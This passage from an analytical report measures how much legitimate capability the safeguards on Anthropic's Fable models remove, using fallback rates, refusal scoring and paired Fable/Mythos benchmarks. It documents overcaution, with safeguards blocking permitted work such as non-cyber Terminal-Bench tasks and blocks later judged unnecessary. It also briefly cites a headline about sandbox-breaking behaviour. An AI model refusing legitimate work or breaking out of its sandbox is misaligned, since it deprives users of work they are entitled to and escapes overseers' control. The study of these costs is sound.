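|---|---|
| Sessions with users, as Anthropic expected | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten varied tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding on the command line | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 100% |

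These figures are consistent because a session with a user can be about anything. But a developer who measured the loss on a random sample of sessions would learn little about its effect on programmers. Suppose 2% of legitimate requests concern biology close to a restricted subject, and the combined restrictions block half of them. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 20 of these, and the overall loss would be only 1 percentage point. If the developer instead tests 500 such biology requests and 500 others, it can measure the 50-point loss directly, then weight the two results by 2% and 98% to get the overall loss. General benchmarks also contain few requests close to restricted subjects, while false-refusal test sets contain too many, so the developer should report the results for each group separately.

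Long tasks need their own group too, since each extra step is another point where a restriction could block the agent. The results should show how the loss changes with task length and how often the agent finishes the task after being blocked.

Tasks with alternative routes are harder to identify in advance. A developer can look for them by running the unrestricted agent several times on each task and recording which tools it uses. If the agent sometimes solves a task by searching the web and sometimes by reading local files, the task belongs in any test that restricts both. The developer can then remove each route alone to confirm that the other is sufficient.

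### Scoring refusals and fallbacks

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that Vals AI, an independent evaluator, measured for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards had blocked, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Mythos 5, which is the same model without those safeguards, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. Compared with Mythos 5, Fable 5 appears to lose about 1 point with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and nearly 39 without it, though the two organizations' test conditions may differ.

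Both numbers describe something users experience. When a safeguard triggers in Anthropic's apps, the request automatically goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. In the company's API, the request is refused unless the customer has set up a fallback. The utility of the same stack therefore depends on how a person accesses it, so a developer should test each access method separately.

Averaging over many subjects hides most of this loss. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

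Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, published only blended scores, which counted a fallback answer the same as Fable's own. Blended scores are reasonable for a customer choosing a product, but they do not show how much ability the safeguards removed. Agents' Last Exam reported results with and without fallback separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

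GPT-5.5's results suggest that the diverted tasks were not harder than the others, because it passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed itself and 24.0% of the whole set. Fable's three pass rates are consistent with each other only if about 15% of the tasks were diverted, but the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. They may have counted refusals and diversions differently.

A developer can avoid such uncertainty by recording the outcome of every task separately:

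- whether the intended model solved it, gave a wrong answer or refused
- whether a filter blocked it, and which one
- whether a fallback model took over, at what point, and whether that model solved it
- how long the task took and how much it cost, including retries and time spent waiting for approval

Delay and cost need to be measured separately from the success rate because a task can succeed and still become less worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 tasks cost $1 each and the unrestricted system solves 800, so each solved task costs $1.25. If the combined restrictions raise the cost to $1.10 per task and the system solves 780, each solved task costs $1.41. The success rate has fallen by 2 percentage points, but the cost per solved task has risen by 13%.

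Anthropic's API makes part of this record easier to keep because it returns a category with each refusal. The category shows which safeguard blocked the request, but not whether another would have blocked it anyway.

### Telling an inability from a refusal

Restrictions that make a model perform worse without notice are harder to measure than those that produce a clear refusal message, which is easy to count. Anthropic originally protected Fable 5 against use in building advanced AI models by altering its capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and a tester who saw only the wrong answers could have mistaken them for the model's own limits. Two days after the launch, Anthropic updated the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model instead.

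Even a fallback can confuse users who overlook it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned to the market in July. An outside test found that the weights had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, records the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

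The most direct check is to repeat a failed task with the outer safeguards switched off. If the model succeeds consistently, a safeguard caused the failure. If it still fails, the cause may be in its weights, and other tests can help distinguish missing knowledge from trained reluctance.

A tester can put the necessary information in the prompt. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer about how a virus enters a cell. If it answers correctly when given a textbook passage, the problem was probably missing knowledge. If it declines to discuss the passage, the subject is causing the refusal. With multiple-choice questions, the tester can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. A model that refuses in writing but consistently gives the correct option the highest probability still has the knowledge. A third test is to train the model a little more on harmless text. If the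 ability quickly returns, the restriction had mostly suppressed it.

These tests show whether the developer could restore the ability by lifting a restriction or would have to retrain the model. They do not change L(S), since the user gets no useful answer in either case.

### One model with and without its safeguards

Frontier developers rarely publish scores for the same model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic's paired releases are the clearest exception. The June 2026 system card gives both scores on several tests, along with scores for Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

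| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 95.5 | 95 | 0.5 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software faults | 80.3 | 80 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 | 83.4 |

The safeguards barely lowered scores on three of the four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, they removed 3.7 points of the new model's 5.3-point lead over the old one. The table omits ProgramBench because the cyber classifiers block its central task, so Anthropic did not report a separate result for Fable 5.

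The 3.7-point loss on Terminal-Bench is larger than expected from the fallback rate alone. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of the trials. If Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by its average of 5.3 points in those trials, the loss would be 0.209 × 5.3, or about 1.1 points. For the fallback to explain the full loss, the average score in those trials would have to drop by about 18 points. The classifiers may have intervened on tasks where Mythos 5 had an unusually large lead, or switching models mid-task may itself lower scores.

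Chance could also explain the 3.7-point difference. Each score comes from five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If all 445 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, so the difference would not be statistically significant. Comparing the two versions task by task could be more precise, because both attempted the same tasks.

The next release makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points between the two versions on Terminal-Bench. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, and paddo notes that the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. If so, the entire loss was on legitimate work. But if the same few tasks affected both releases, the two results are not fully independent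 evidence.

The Mythos versions still have some restrictions, so the gap measures only the loss that the extra safeguards add. If those restrictions also do some harm, the gap is less than the full L(S).

Comparing successive Fable models is less useful, because Anthropic changes the model and its safeguards together. Fewer interventions on scientific tasks could partly explain the rise from 24.7% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and a comparison with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same test would show how much of the rise they explain.

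Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the pair it released in November 2026 also shares one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If these two categories account for nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

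These figures come closest to separating the effects of the different safeguards, but they count blocks rather than lost tasks. The fallback is now Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, so a block in one field may take more capability away from the user than a block in the other. No published comparison gives the model's score with only the cyber safeguards or only the biology safeguards in force, and without those scores nobody can calculate how the two sets of safeguards interact.

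Outside evaluators cannot supply the missing measurements. They had no access to Mythos 5, and some withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations for that reason. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so an outside score may soon be out of date.

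Anthropic may already have most of the model versions needed for an interaction test. It gives organizations access to Mythos through one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. If each program lifts only the safeguards for its own field, the test's four conditions would be Fable, the two partly restricted versions, and a version with both sets of safeguards lifted. The most informative tasks would involve both fields, such as repairing a security fault in a laboratory's DNA analysis software.
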